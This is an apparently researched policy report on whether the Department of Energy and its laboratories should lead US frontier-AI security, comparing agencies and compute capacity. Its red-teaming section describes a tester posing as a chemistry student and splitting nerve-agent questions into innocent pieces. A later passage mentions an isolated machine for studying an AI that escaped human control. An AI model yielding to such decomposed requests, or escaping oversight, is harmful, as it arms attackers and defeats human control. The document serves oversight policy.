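# The Department of Energy and Its National Laboratories as the Lead Agency for Frontier AI Security

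## The Department of Energy and its national laboratories

The United States Department of Energy, a cabinet department, runs federal energy programs, funds much of the country's research in the physical sciences, and designs and maintains the nation's nuclear weapons. Its 17 national laboratories range from particle accelerators to warhead design centers, and several house some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Some people argue that the Department should therefore lead the federal government's work on the security risks of the most capable AI models. A lead agency sets the rules or makes the decisions and answers for the result, which is a much larger job than lending people, machines or tests to another agency that decides.

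Much of the case for the Department rests on its past, because it descends from the organization that built the atomic bomb.

### From the Manhattan Project to the Department

In August 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt that a nuclear chain reaction might make extremely powerful bombs possible. Roosevelt started a research program, and in 1942 the Army Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District to design and produce the first atomic bomb. According to the Department of Energy's history, the project employed 130,000 workers at its peak and had spent $2.2 billion by the end of the war. Few of the workers were government scientists. Roosevelt's officials lacked the technical and managerial capacity to do the work themselves, so they brought in industrial companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide under federal supervision. In the 2024 essay *Putting the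 [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, Daniel Poneman, the Department's deputy secretary from 2009 to 2014, traces the way the laboratories operate now to that wartime choice.

After the war Congress debated whether the military or civilians should control atomic energy, and chose civilians. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission, whose five commissioners the President appointed, and gave it the bomb project's factories and laboratories. In its early years the Commission mostly made weapons and developed reactors for the Navy, and the government kept a monopoly on the technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended that monopoly by allowing private companies to build nuclear power plants, and it authorized the Commission to regulate them. By the mid-1960s utilities had 75 plants on order.

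The Atomic Energy Commission was developing reactors, promoting them to industry and deciding whether they were safe enough to run. Doubts about combining these roles contributed to its abolition, and the energy crisis of the 1970s gave Congress a further reason to reorganize. President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974, and the two agencies that replaced the Commission opened on January 19, 1975, according to *Atomic Fission*, by the government historians Wellock and Boyle (2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety regulation of the civilian nuclear industry, along with just under 2,000 of the Commission's employees. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over the research, the laboratories and the weapons program, along with about 6,300 employees.

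Congress was not sure that an agency for new energy sources should also make nuclear weapons. The new agency and the Department of Defense studied the question for a year and recommended leaving the weapons program with the agency. The agency lasted less than three years. On October 1, 1977, it merged with other bodies into the Department of Energy, which kept the weapons program and the laboratories and added federal power marketing, energy conservation and the collection of energy statistics. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission remained separate and still regulates reactor safety and radiation protection.

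The Atomic Energy Commission regulated a dangerous private industry, but its regulatory staff and legal powers went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975. The Department inherited the older agency's work of developing nuclear technology and making weapons.

### The Department today

Nuclear weapons still dominate the budget. The figures below, in billions of dollars, come from the Department of Energy's *Budget in Brief* (2026), published in April.

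| | Fiscal 2026, enacted | Fiscal 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|
| Whole Department | 49.10 | 53.91 |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | 25.40 | 32.80 |
| Office of Science | 8.25 | 7.14 |
| Environmental cleanup | 8.56 | 8.18 |
| Artificial Intelligence and Quantum | none | 1.20 |

Most of the cleanup money goes to sites that the weapons program contaminated. Including that money and some smaller items, defense accounts for about 69 percent of the 2026 total.

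The last row is new. The Department wants an Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum to coordinate all its AI research, and the $1.2 billion would support AI supercomputers at two of its laboratories, Argonne in Illinois and Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The money would come from unspent funds from the 2021 infrastructure law, so it adds nothing to the total. The Office of Science, which pays for most of the Department's basic research, would lose 13 percent. These are the administration's requests, and Congress had not settled them by mid-November 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its energy and water bill only on November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year.

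The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the largest single part of the Department. It maintains the weapons stockpile, which Poneman puts at more than 3,700 warheads, works to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, responds to nuclear and radiological emergencies, and supplies the Navy with reactors and fuel. The Congressional Research Service, in *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026), calls it a "semiautonomous agency". Its head answers to the Secretary of Energy, but other Department officials cannot give orders to its staff. A proposal to give "the Department" an AI task could therefore involve quite different organizations. Knowledge of how to build a nuclear weapon is almost entirely within NNSA, whereas the supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge belong to laboratories under the Office of Science.

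### The laboratories, and who works for whom

Each of the 17 laboratories has one Department office as its steward. The Office of Science has ten, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Science National Laboratories*. They range from Fermilab, which focuses solely on particle physics, to laboratories such as Argonne that work across many sciences. NNSA has the three weapons laboratories. The other four answer to offices for particular kinds of energy or for cleanup. For example, Idaho National Laboratory helps competing companies develop new reactor designs, and Savannah River in South Carolina does applied research for the cleanup program.

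The weapons laboratories matter most to the security argument. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, dates from 1943 and designed the first atomic bombs. Lawrence Livermore, in California, opened in 1952 as a second, rival design center. Sandia, with its main site in Albuquerque and another at Livermore, engineers the non-nuclear parts of the weapons, such as the arming and firing systems, and also does a good deal of work on nonproliferation and cybersecurity. A Wikipedia table, *United States Department of Energy National Laboratories*, lists about 35,000 employees and annual budgets of nearly $12 billion for the three together. Headcounts vary by source, however. The table lists some 14,400 people at Sandia, while the laboratories' joint website, *Our Labs*, lists 10,600.

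Hardly any of the laboratories' staff are federal employees. The Department hires outside organizations to staff and manage the government-owned laboratories under management and operating contracts. At Los Alamos, for example, the government owns the buildings and equipment and pays for the research, but the staff work for Triad National Security, a company that a research nonprofit and two university systems formed to run the laboratory. Triad has held the contract since 2018. Honeywell, the industrial conglomerate, has run Sandia since 2017. If the Department gives a contract to another organization, the staff usually keep their jobs but change employers.

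Contractors run most of the laboratories, but the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which works on fossil fuels, has federal staff and no operating contractor. Some laboratories stand on land leased from universities. The Department evaluates the contractors, and at the Office of Science laboratories the yearly evaluation determines the contractor's fee and can add years to its contract.

Poneman, who helped to run the Department, writes that some 14,000 federal officials supervise its more than 95,000 contractors "(at least theoretically!)". This ratio affects what the Department could do about AI. Contractor employees have most of the relevant knowledge, and they can test a model and write up what they find. But the much smaller group of federal officials must make any decision with legal force, such as whether a company may release the model.

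Many laboratory employees hold security clearances. Those in weapons work handle Restricted Data, the legal category of nuclear weapons information that is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it.

### Frontier models, weights and red-teaming

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Last year's frontier model may be ordinary now, and lawmakers want a definition based on something they can measure. Bills often define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, meaning individual arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. A machine that performed a billion billion operations every second would need a little over three years to do that many. This threshold is useful because a developer knows roughly where a model will fall before training begins. However, computation is an imperfect measure of ability,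 and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount.

The Trump administration has used a different test. Executive Order 14409, which the President signed on June 2, 2026, concerns "covered frontier models", which are identified by measuring their skill at cyber operations against a classified threshold. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order does not define the term and leaves officials to do so later. A model could well be a frontier model under a bill but not a covered one under the order, or the reverse.

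Training a model means repeatedly adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model does its task well. The finished numbers, called the model weights, contain everything the model has learned. They fit in computer files, so anyone who copies them has the model without paying for the training. A thief with a warhead design still has to find plutonium, but stolen weights need only computers to run on. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, as the Chinese company Z.ai did with GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and no government can recall the copies afterward.

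Red-teaming is testing a system by trying to make it do harmful things. A tester might pose as a chemistry student and ask a model about nerve agents, then rephrase the request and break it into innocent-looking pieces to see whether the model reveals anything dangerous. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a page on the Department of Energy's website, uses the phrase "adversarial testing" for the department's own version, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as well as cyberattacks on the power grid. Someone also has to judge whether the model's answers would really help a bomb maker, and in the nuclear case the people who can do so are mostly at the weapons laboratories.

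### The other agencies

The Department of Energy is one of several agencies with a claim to this work. The Commerce Department has the most direct claim, through a small center at its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Until the autumn of 2026, the center was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On September 29, the President signed an order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and the center is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, without implying superhuman ability. Documents from before the change use the name CAISI for the same office.

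CAISI is the AI industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of models for national security risks, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons are not among those focus areas. The center is supposed to coordinate with other agencies, including the Department of Energy, when developing its methods. In May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under which the center tests their models before release. The center already had arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

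CAISI is tiny for a job of this size. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News on November 8, put its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The Department of Energy's request for its AI and quantum office alone is 120 times CAISI's funding. At the time of the story, the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the reporter that its staff had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office. People who want the Department to lead can point to all this, though Congress could also fix the small budget by giving CAISI more money.

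The National Security Agency (NSA) is part of the Department of Defense, which the administration also calls the Department of War. It intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. Under Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA's director determines which models count as covered frontier models.

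The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends the computer systems of civilian federal agencies and can issue binding directives to them. It also helps operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and local utilities, protect their systems. The order put the Treasury Department in charge of forming a clearinghouse, with the NSA and CISA, where government and industry can coordinate finding and patching software flaws.

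## The argument for making the Department the lead on frontier AI

People who want the Department to lead on frontier AI do not all mean the same job. Leading could mean at least five jobs, and an agency can do any one of them without the others.

- A builder trains AI models. The three weapons laboratories did this on a small scale in 2025, when they produced a prototype, Chandler. They trained one shared model without pooling their raw data, according to insideHPC's *3 National Security Labs, 1 Federated Learning AI Model* (2025). Building it gave them no power over anyone else's models.
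- A secure host runs models in a protected place. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, as CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* describes, but OpenAI built them.
- A tester examines models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute has no direct regulatory powers, yet OpenAI and Anthropic have both published lists of vulnerabilities that it found in their models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.
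- A regulator makes binding rules and enforces them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors and builds none.
- A treaty verifier checks that countries are keeping an agreement. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, one of the precedents in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), inspects countries under the Chemical Weapons Convention, while each country writes and enforces its own chemical laws.

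The Department already does some building, hosting and testing. It does not regulate AI companies, and no international agreement yet provides for inspections of frontier AI.

### Leading and supplying

In any of these roles, an agency can be the lead, which decides and is responsible for the result, or a supplier, which only lends people, machines or tests. Two agencies can also divide a job by subject. The Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) with the Commerce Department divided testing this way. Commerce was to lead unclassified evaluations of AI models for many dangers, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of human control. It was also to lead negotiations with the companies for access to their models, on behalf of both departments. The Department of Energy was to lead evaluations for nuclear and radiological threats, classified or not.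 On other subjects it was mostly a supplier, which would carry out some chemical and biological tests and try to give Commerce time on its supercomputers.

Three months later the Commerce center, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, formed and chaired a task force on testing models for national security risks. The Department and ten of its laboratories joined, along with the Defense Department, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024).

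The Department routinely lends out its laboratories in this way. In September 2023, Energy officials told Congress that their agency was well placed to lead federal AI research. Nextgov's *Energy officials say their agency can lead the federal approach* (2023) reported that one of them, Deputy Secretary David Turk, also reminded lawmakers that the laboratories "work for all the other agencies". Turk meant this to support the Department's case, but it supports keeping the Department a supplier at least as well.

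### The argument in six premises

Hardly anyone makes the whole argument in one place, so this section assembles it, mainly from Poneman's essay, a paper by three Los Alamos researchers, and the findings at the start of the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act*. That 2024 bill would have authorized $2.4 billion a year but did not become law.

1. The government must be able to examine frontier models itself.
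2. Examining them takes very large computers and people who know how to use them.
3. It also takes a place where secrets are safe.
4. Judging whether a model could help someone make weapons takes weapons expertise.
5. Any international agreement on AI would need verification.
6. The Department already has all of these things, and building them anew elsewhere would be slow.

Therefore, the argument concludes, the Department should lead.

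Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) make the most developed case for government examination in the Los Alamos paper *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*. In their example, half a dozen mathematicians, each earning $20,000 a month, look for a new way to break a code by factoring large numbers. A very efficient team might have one promising idea a year, at a cost of perhaps a million dollars. They estimate that AI agents can generate and test a thousand new algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. At those prices, an AI attempt is worth making even if it is about a million times less likely to succeed than the human team's. A rival country could therefore make an enormous number of attempts and would need only one to work. No theory predicts what 100,000 AI agents on a supercomputer would find, so they think the United States has to try it.

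As they acknowledge, this works only where answers are easy to check. A new factoring method can be checked easily, but checking a new warhead design requires the simulation codes and test data of a weapons laboratory. That probably strengthens the laboratories' claim to the nuclear part of the work. However, the paper is mostly about using frontier models at scale to look for threats, which is different from inspecting a company's new model before release. Someone could accept everything in the paper and still think the company should decide when to release.

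According to the Senate bill's findings, the laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, and the Department has led the world for decades in building the most powerful computers. Poneman points to three of the world's fastest supercomputers, at Livermore, Argonne and Oak Ridge, and to the computer scientists who built and run them.

Poneman also points out that the Department and its predecessors have kept nuclear information secret since the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and he thinks the habit is now part of the contractors' culture. He extends the argument to private companies' secrets, which matters because a laboratory that tested models from several developers would learn things about each that the others would want to know. His example is Idaho National Laboratory, which works for rival reactor developers and keeps their projects apart with separate teams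 of scientists and strict confidentiality agreements.

As evidence of the Department's weapons expertise, the bill's findings cite NNSA's data on nuclear deterrence and strategic weapons, which they call the best in the world. The Department had also begun to apply this expertise to AI by September 2024, when Helena Fu, then director of its Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, testified at a hearing that NNSA was pairing data scientists with nuclear and radiological experts to test both open and proprietary models (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research*, 2025).

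Neither Poneman nor the bill's findings mention the verification premise, which comes from other writers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that countries are unlikely to accept limits on AI if they cannot tell whether their rivals are cheating, and that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on verification. Jason Pruet, one of the Los Alamos authors, came close to this premise when he said in *Q&A with Jason Pruet* (Dickman, 2025) that new kinds of international agreements might be the only way to manage the risks of AI. The Department's claim in this area rests on its nuclear work. According to the National Academies, Los Alamos helps develop methods of arms control verification and has supported International Atomic Energy Agency inspections for 50 years, including with specialized training.

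Senator Joe Manchin, who sponsored the bill with Senator Lisa Murkowski, gave the argument's last premise when he chaired the 2024 hearing. He said the country did "not need to start from scratch" because it could build on what the Department and its laboratories already had. He seems to have been thinking of money at least as much as speed, since he asked the witnesses whether the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, was duplicating the Department's work in computing. Fu did not agree and called the two agencies' roles "very, very complementary".

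The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* rejects this premise. It proposes a new laboratory under the Commerce Department, on the grounds that no existing federal institution has enough flexibility, scale and technical depth. The federation's companion proposal, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, would instead enlarge the Commerce center and make it the lead on large-scale AI risks.

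Most of the sources that support this argument do not conclude that the Department should lead on frontier AI. The bill's first finding gives the Department "a leading role", but in using AI for its own missions in security, science and energy. Generous and colleagues do not call for the Department to lead the government's work on AI. Poneman says the Department has "the deepest technical competence" in the executive branch and expects it to have a vital role, but he wants the President to direct AI policy from the White House, with the Department as a partner to State, Defense, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, comes closest to making the Department the lead, since it would have the Secretary of Energy run a program to evaluate advanced AI.

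### What Los Alamos's own researchers want to change

The Los Alamos paper casts doubt on the claim that the Department already has what it needs. Generous and colleagues write that neither the laboratories nor the rest of the defense establishment is working on AI at the scale needed to avoid a strategic surprise. They ask the weapons laboratories to make several changes without waiting for Congress or the White House to decide on a national program.

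The largest is an "AI Factory for Defense Science", a computing center big enough to run a great many AI agents built on frontier models. Laboratory staff would use it to look for threats and to speed up their own weapons and security work. The authors guess, without giving evidence, that rival countries are using, or will soon use, such systems to produce tens of thousands of military breakthroughs a week. They call this guess reasonable, but the number looks too high to take literally. Their case for the center depends much less on that number than on the low cost of each AI attempt.

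They also want the laboratories to rebuild ordinary scientific and administrative work around AI, which they expect to force hard financial decisions. They want the laboratories to explain more clearly to the country's leaders how the threats are changing, and write that the laboratories have "so far not been effective" at this. To test new ways of working, they propose a new organization inside the laboratories, protected from the existing rules, structures and culture. They also suggest a machine with no connection to outside networks for studying how an AI might behave if it escaped human control.

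The paper's proposal for a new organization sheltered from the present laboratories implies doubt that they are ready. The paper better supports a weaker premise, that the Department has a good base to build on. That may well be true, but then the comparison is between enlarging the laboratories and enlarging something else, and the Department's head start is smaller.

### Poneman's limits on the Manhattan Project comparison

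Much of the argument's appeal comes from history, but Poneman limits the comparison. He opens by asking whether the United States needs a Manhattan Project for AI and mostly answers no, writing that the analogy "breaks down rather quickly". Governments can no longer hope to monopolize the technology. The main actors, the intellectual property and the investment are in private companies, which are racing for a market that some have valued at $14 quadrillion, a figure he treats as very uncertain and perhaps wildly overstated.

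He thinks the institution the project left behind does carry over, with its contractors, laboratories and experience of secrecy. But he sees a weakness in the Department's pace. It has traditionally built supercomputers in six-year cycles, while Nvidia and AMD had announced new AI chips every year. He concludes that the laboratories must adopt the private sector's technology to stay among the leaders in computing.

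He also argues that Congress should pass a comprehensive act on the deployment, use and export of AI, modeled on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. That precedent is slightly awkward for the Department, which did not inherit the act's licensing powers. He adds that data centers need a great deal of electricity and that the Department knows about power generation. This is a good reason to involve the Department in building data centers, but it has little bearing on who should judge whether a model is dangerous.

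### What the argument leaves unsaid

The six premises, even if all true, describe only what the Department has. A lead agency also has to get companies to cooperate, run a program competently and make decisions that people accept as fair, and the argument needs a further premise for each of these.

One assumption is that the Department can oblige companies to take part, or attract them. In the 1940s the government owned the work and paid the contractors, but today's frontier developers own their models and do not need the Department's money. Poneman's point about protecting trade secrets is an argument that they would take part willingly, and some have, as OpenAI did at Los Alamos. But a company willing to sell its model to a laboratory may be less willing to let that laboratory delay its next release. In the 2024 memorandum, the Department left the negotiations over access to Commerce.

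Another is that the Department would run the program well. At the 2024 hearing Senator John Barrasso, the committee's senior Republican, accused the Department and its laboratories of failing to take Chinese espionage seriously. Fu conceded at the same hearing that companies paid AI specialists "quite a lot more" than the laboratories did, though she said people came for the mission and the machines. A supplier with these problems may lose some staff or secrets, but if the Department were the lead, the country's whole system of oversight would depend on its fixing them.

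The argument also assumes that the Department would judge impartially. The 2024 bill would have had it develop "best-in-class" AI models, form partnerships with AI companies and evaluate the risks of AI, all within one program. An official whose colleagues depend on a company's model has a reason to go easy on it. The people making the case often have a stake in it too. By August 2023 the laboratories were seeking support in Congress for a multi-billion-dollar AI initiative, according to *DOE Labs Pitching Major AI R&D Initiative to Congress* (Taylor, 2023). Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026) proposes both a framework to guide the national effort and sustained investment in Los Alamos. Their arguments may still be right, but their stake is a reason to look for support from people with less to gain.

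### If another agency led

If Commerce led on frontier AI and borrowed the laboratories' people and machines, the government could still examine models itself. It would have the same supercomputers, secure buildings and weapons scientists, and the same experience of inspections if a treaty came. So even if all six premises are true, the country could use everything they describe without making the Department the lead. The case for making it the lead therefore depends on what would go wrong with the borrowing.

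In the 2024 memorandum, the Department promised only its "best effort within existing processes" when Commerce asked for computer time. The agreement transferred no money, was not legally binding and let either side leave on 30 days' notice. If Commerce had needed an urgent test while the weapons program was using the machines, it could have asked for time on them but not insisted. Commerce officials also needed security clearances and a specific need to know before they could learn classified results, so an official without them might have had to make a decision about a model from a vague summary.

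A single agency in charge of everything would avoid most of these problems. But Congress could reduce them fairly cheaply by reserving computer time, paying the laboratories for their work and giving enough Commerce staff the security clearances to read the results. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill calls for Energy, NIST team-up on AI evaluations* describes a bill along these lines, the TEST AI Act, under which the laboratories would play a large part in a pilot to develop standards for measuring AI systems.

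A lead agency that borrows the laboratories' expertise still needs enough expert staff of its own to request the right tests and recognize poor results. If the Commerce center stays this small, the laboratories could end up making the real decisions without being accountable for them. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, from Horizon, an organization that places technical experts in federal offices, names the laboratories as a plausible home for model testing if the center shrinks. In mid-2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, pointed to the Department as one place where testing for weapons risks could go. The center's weakness is probably the best practical argument for giving the Department a larger role, though it would no longer apply if the center grew stronger.

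The White House does not seem to have given much weight in 2026 to which agencies owned the relevant assets. The President put Treasury in charge of the new clearinghouse for software flaws, although it had no supercomputers or weapons scientists to offer and, as Horizon notes, had done little on AI policy before that year. The same executive order gave the Department of Energy no task.

Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the full results of testing a model on them may contain Restricted Data, and few people outside NNSA and its laboratories could both see and understand those results. Any other lead agency would have to take the Department's conclusions largely on trust, so it makes sense for the Department to lead on nuclear weapons, as it did under the 2024 memorandum.

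## Government supercomputers compared with private AI data centers

The argument's second premise is that examining frontier models takes very large computers and people who know how to use them, and that the Department has both. Three of its computers, El Capitan at Livermore, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne, rank second, third and fourth in the November 2026 edition of the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). They held the first three places until June, when LineShine, in Shenzhen, overtook them. However, the TOP500 ranks machines by their speed at a kind of arithmetic that AI rarely needs.

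### What exascale means

An exascale computer performs at least 10^18 (a billion billion) calculations a second, a speed called an exaflop. The TOP500 measures speed by timing each machine as it solves a huge system of linear equations, a test called High Performance Linpack. The test uses double precision, which stores each number in 64 bits and keeps about 16 significant digits. Simulations of warheads or the climate need this precision because each step starts from the result of the one before, so small rounding errors can build up until the answer is useless.

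Training an AI model also consists mostly of multiplying and adding, but it works with much less precise numbers. Each adjustment to the weights is a small, noisy correction based on a sample of the training data, and later corrections tend to cancel the rounding errors. Developers therefore do most of the training calculations in 16-bit or 8-bit formats, and often run the finished model in 4-bit ones. An 8-bit format can represent at most 256 values. Shorter numbers need simpler circuits and move faster between memory and processor, so the same chip can do many more calculations a second.

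According to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), each graphics processing unit (GPU) in its newest machine, Lux, can do 78 trillion double-precision calculations a second, or 5,000 trillion in the 8-bit format, which is 64 times as many. With just over 4,000 GPUs, Lux has a theoretical peak of 0.317 exaflops for simulation and 20 exaflops for AI training. It ranked 14th in the November TOP500 with a measured 0.221 exaflops, about an eighth of El Capitan's speed, although the two are probably much closer on AI work.

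A second benchmark, HPL-MxP, is closer to AI work. It solves the same kind of equations mostly in low precision and then corrects the answer. *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026), in the Russian computing magazine Открытые системы, gives November scores of 16.7 exaflops for El Capitan, 11.6 for Aurora and 11.4 for Frontier. According to TOP500 (2026), LineShine, the fastest machine in double precision, scored only 7.92 in June because it uses ordinary processors and no GPUs.

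Lux's 20 exaflops is a theoretical peak, which real programs do not reach, so it cannot be compared directly with El Capitan's measured 16.7. Stephen Streiffer, Oak Ridge's director, told Reuters in October 2025 that Lux would have three times El Capitan's AI performance (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The published figures do not obviously support this. Even Lux's 4-bit peak of 40 exaflops is only 2.4 times El Capitan's score, though Streiffer may have been using another measure.

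Announcements of new machines can be even more misleading. The headline figure for Argonne's two planned Nvidia machines, Solstice and Equinox, was 2,200 exaflops. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. govt* explains that this is a 4-bit figure for both machines together. It is about 1,200 times El Capitan's TOP500 score, but the two numbers are not directly comparable. Nvidia rates 100,000 of the same chips at about 1,000 exaflops for training.

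### Which machines exist, and who may use them

The table gives speeds in exaflops and power in megawatts. The low-precision speeds are HPL-MxP measurements for the first three machines and peak speeds for the others. Equinox's figure is one-tenth of Nvidia's figure for Solstice because Equinox has one-tenth as many chips.

| Machine and laboratory | Main chips | Status, late 2026 | Double precision | Low precision | Power |
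|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, Livermore | AMD MI300A | Running | 1.809 | 16.7 | 29.7 |
| Frontier, Oak Ridge | AMD MI250X | Running | 1.353 | 11.4 | 24.6 |
| Aurora, Argonne | Intel GPU Max | Running | 1.012 | 11.6 | 38.7 |
| Lux, Oak Ridge | 4,000 AMD MI355X | Running | 0.221 | 20 | |
| Equinox, Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | In installation | | about 100 | |
| Solstice, Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia | Planned | | about 1,000 | 200 |
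| Discovery, Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X | Due 2028 | | | |

The government paid for Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan, and the Exascale Computing Project prepared software for them. El Capitan is used mainly for the nuclear weapons program, while researchers from universities, companies and other laboratories compete for time on Frontier and Aurora.

AMD is investing in Lux alongside the Department, and the Oak Ridge facility operates the machine on the Department's behalf. Half of its 3.5 million node-hours a year (a node is a group of eight GPUs) go to the Genesis Mission, the Department's program for using AI in science. The other half is for paying users. AMD will use some of that time for its own development and offer some to public or private partners, who must buy at least 175,000 node-hours per six-month period. *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reported on November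 20 that the machine was live. TechInformed's *US Department of Energy and AMD to deploy two AI supercomputers* puts the deal for Lux and its larger successor, Discovery, at more than $1 billion in combined public and private money. The Oak Ridge laboratory expects delivery of Discovery in 2028.

It is less clear who is paying for the Argonne machines. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* describes a partnership in which Oracle would also give the Department immediate access to Oracle's existing computers. The budget request for the Department's new AI office includes money for Argonne's machines, so taxpayers would probably pay for part of them.

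Equinox was due in 2026, but it apparently had not opened by late November, since Lux was reported to be the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live. The plans for Solstice seem to have changed. The original announcement specified Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but *NVIDIA, DOE Build 100K-GPU Supercomputer for Science*, a gentic news summary of a later Nvidia announcement, lists the newer Vera Rubin chips and 5,000 exaflops. The new version would be better but might arrive later. Los Alamos is also getting two Vera Rubin machines, Mission and Vision, which NNSA (2026) expects to fully deploy in 2027 and 2028.

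### How long a frontier training run would take

The bills that set a threshold of 10^26 operations usually count an 8-bit operation the same as a 64-bit one. A machine that sustained 10^19 operations a second would take 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach that threshold.

A training run of that size is roughly what the Department's present machines could manage. At their HPL-MxP speeds, Frontier and Aurora would each take about 100 days and El Capitan about 69. Real training is slower than the benchmark because thousands of chips must repeatedly stop to exchange results, so 116 days is a fairly optimistic estimate for any of them. Lux would need 116 days if it sustained half its peak speed. The run would use about 1.4 million node-hours, or four-fifths of the Genesis Mission's share for a year.

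Each of these runs would occupy an entire national supercomputer for about four months, keeping out its other users, to produce one model at the bottom of the frontier range. A model at ten times the threshold would take more than three years at the same speed.

The planned machines would change this. If they sustained half their peak speed, Equinox could complete a 10^26-operation training run in about 23 days and Solstice in a little over two days. So the Department could probably train a model above the legal threshold once Equinox is running. The model might not perform well, though, because much of a frontier model's ability comes from its data and from methods that companies keep secret.

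### The gap with private data centers

The largest AI data center in operation is Colossus 2, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated the power capacity of Colossus 2's computing equipment at 946 megawatts. El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora together draw 93 megawatts, about a tenth as much. At its planned 200 megawatts, Solstice would reach about a fifth of Colossus 2's capacity.

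Comparing power use understates the gap, because newer AI chips do far more low-precision work per watt. Solstice's original plan implied about 5 exaflops per megawatt on paper, whereas El Capitan's HPL-MxP score implies about 0.6. If Colossus 2's chips are about as efficient as Solstice's, its peak is about 4,700 exaflops. At half that speed, it could do 10^26 operations in about 12 hours. This estimate is rough, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor for any machine the Department now runs to be comparable.

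Private data centers are also growing faster. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports a deal for a campus that would have 50 times Solstice's power if fully built. According to Открытые системы, Epoch AI estimated that five American cloud companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Most of this capacity is missing from the TOP500 because owners decide whether to submit their machines. In the June top ten, the only machine from an American cloud company was Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place, and Colossus 2 did not appear. Only 27 new systems joined the November list, the fewest in its history. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) connects this with AI data centers taking up the new hardware.

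The Department still leads the country in supercomputers for high-precision simulation. It needs these simulations for weapons work, and commercial AI data centers would run them comparatively badly. But that lead has little bearing on whether the Department can match private companies' computing for AI.

### Testing takes far less computing than training

Most of the security work on a frontier model starts after someone else has trained it, and running a finished model takes very little computation compared with training it. If testers gave a model 10,000 tasks with 100 attempts at each, and it wrote 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt, it would produce 10^11 tokens. Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, so a model that used a trillion weights per token would need about 2 × 10^23 operations, or 0.2 percent of the training threshold of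 10^26 operations.

The smallest block of time that Lux sells is six months of continuous use of 40 nodes, or 320 GPUs. Chips usually run a model well below their peak speed because they spend much of the time waiting for data from memory. At a tenth of peak speed, the 320 GPUs would finish the whole set of tests in about two weeks, so they could run about a dozen such sets in six months. One node has 2.3 terabytes of GPU memory, enough to hold a trillion weights at one byte each.

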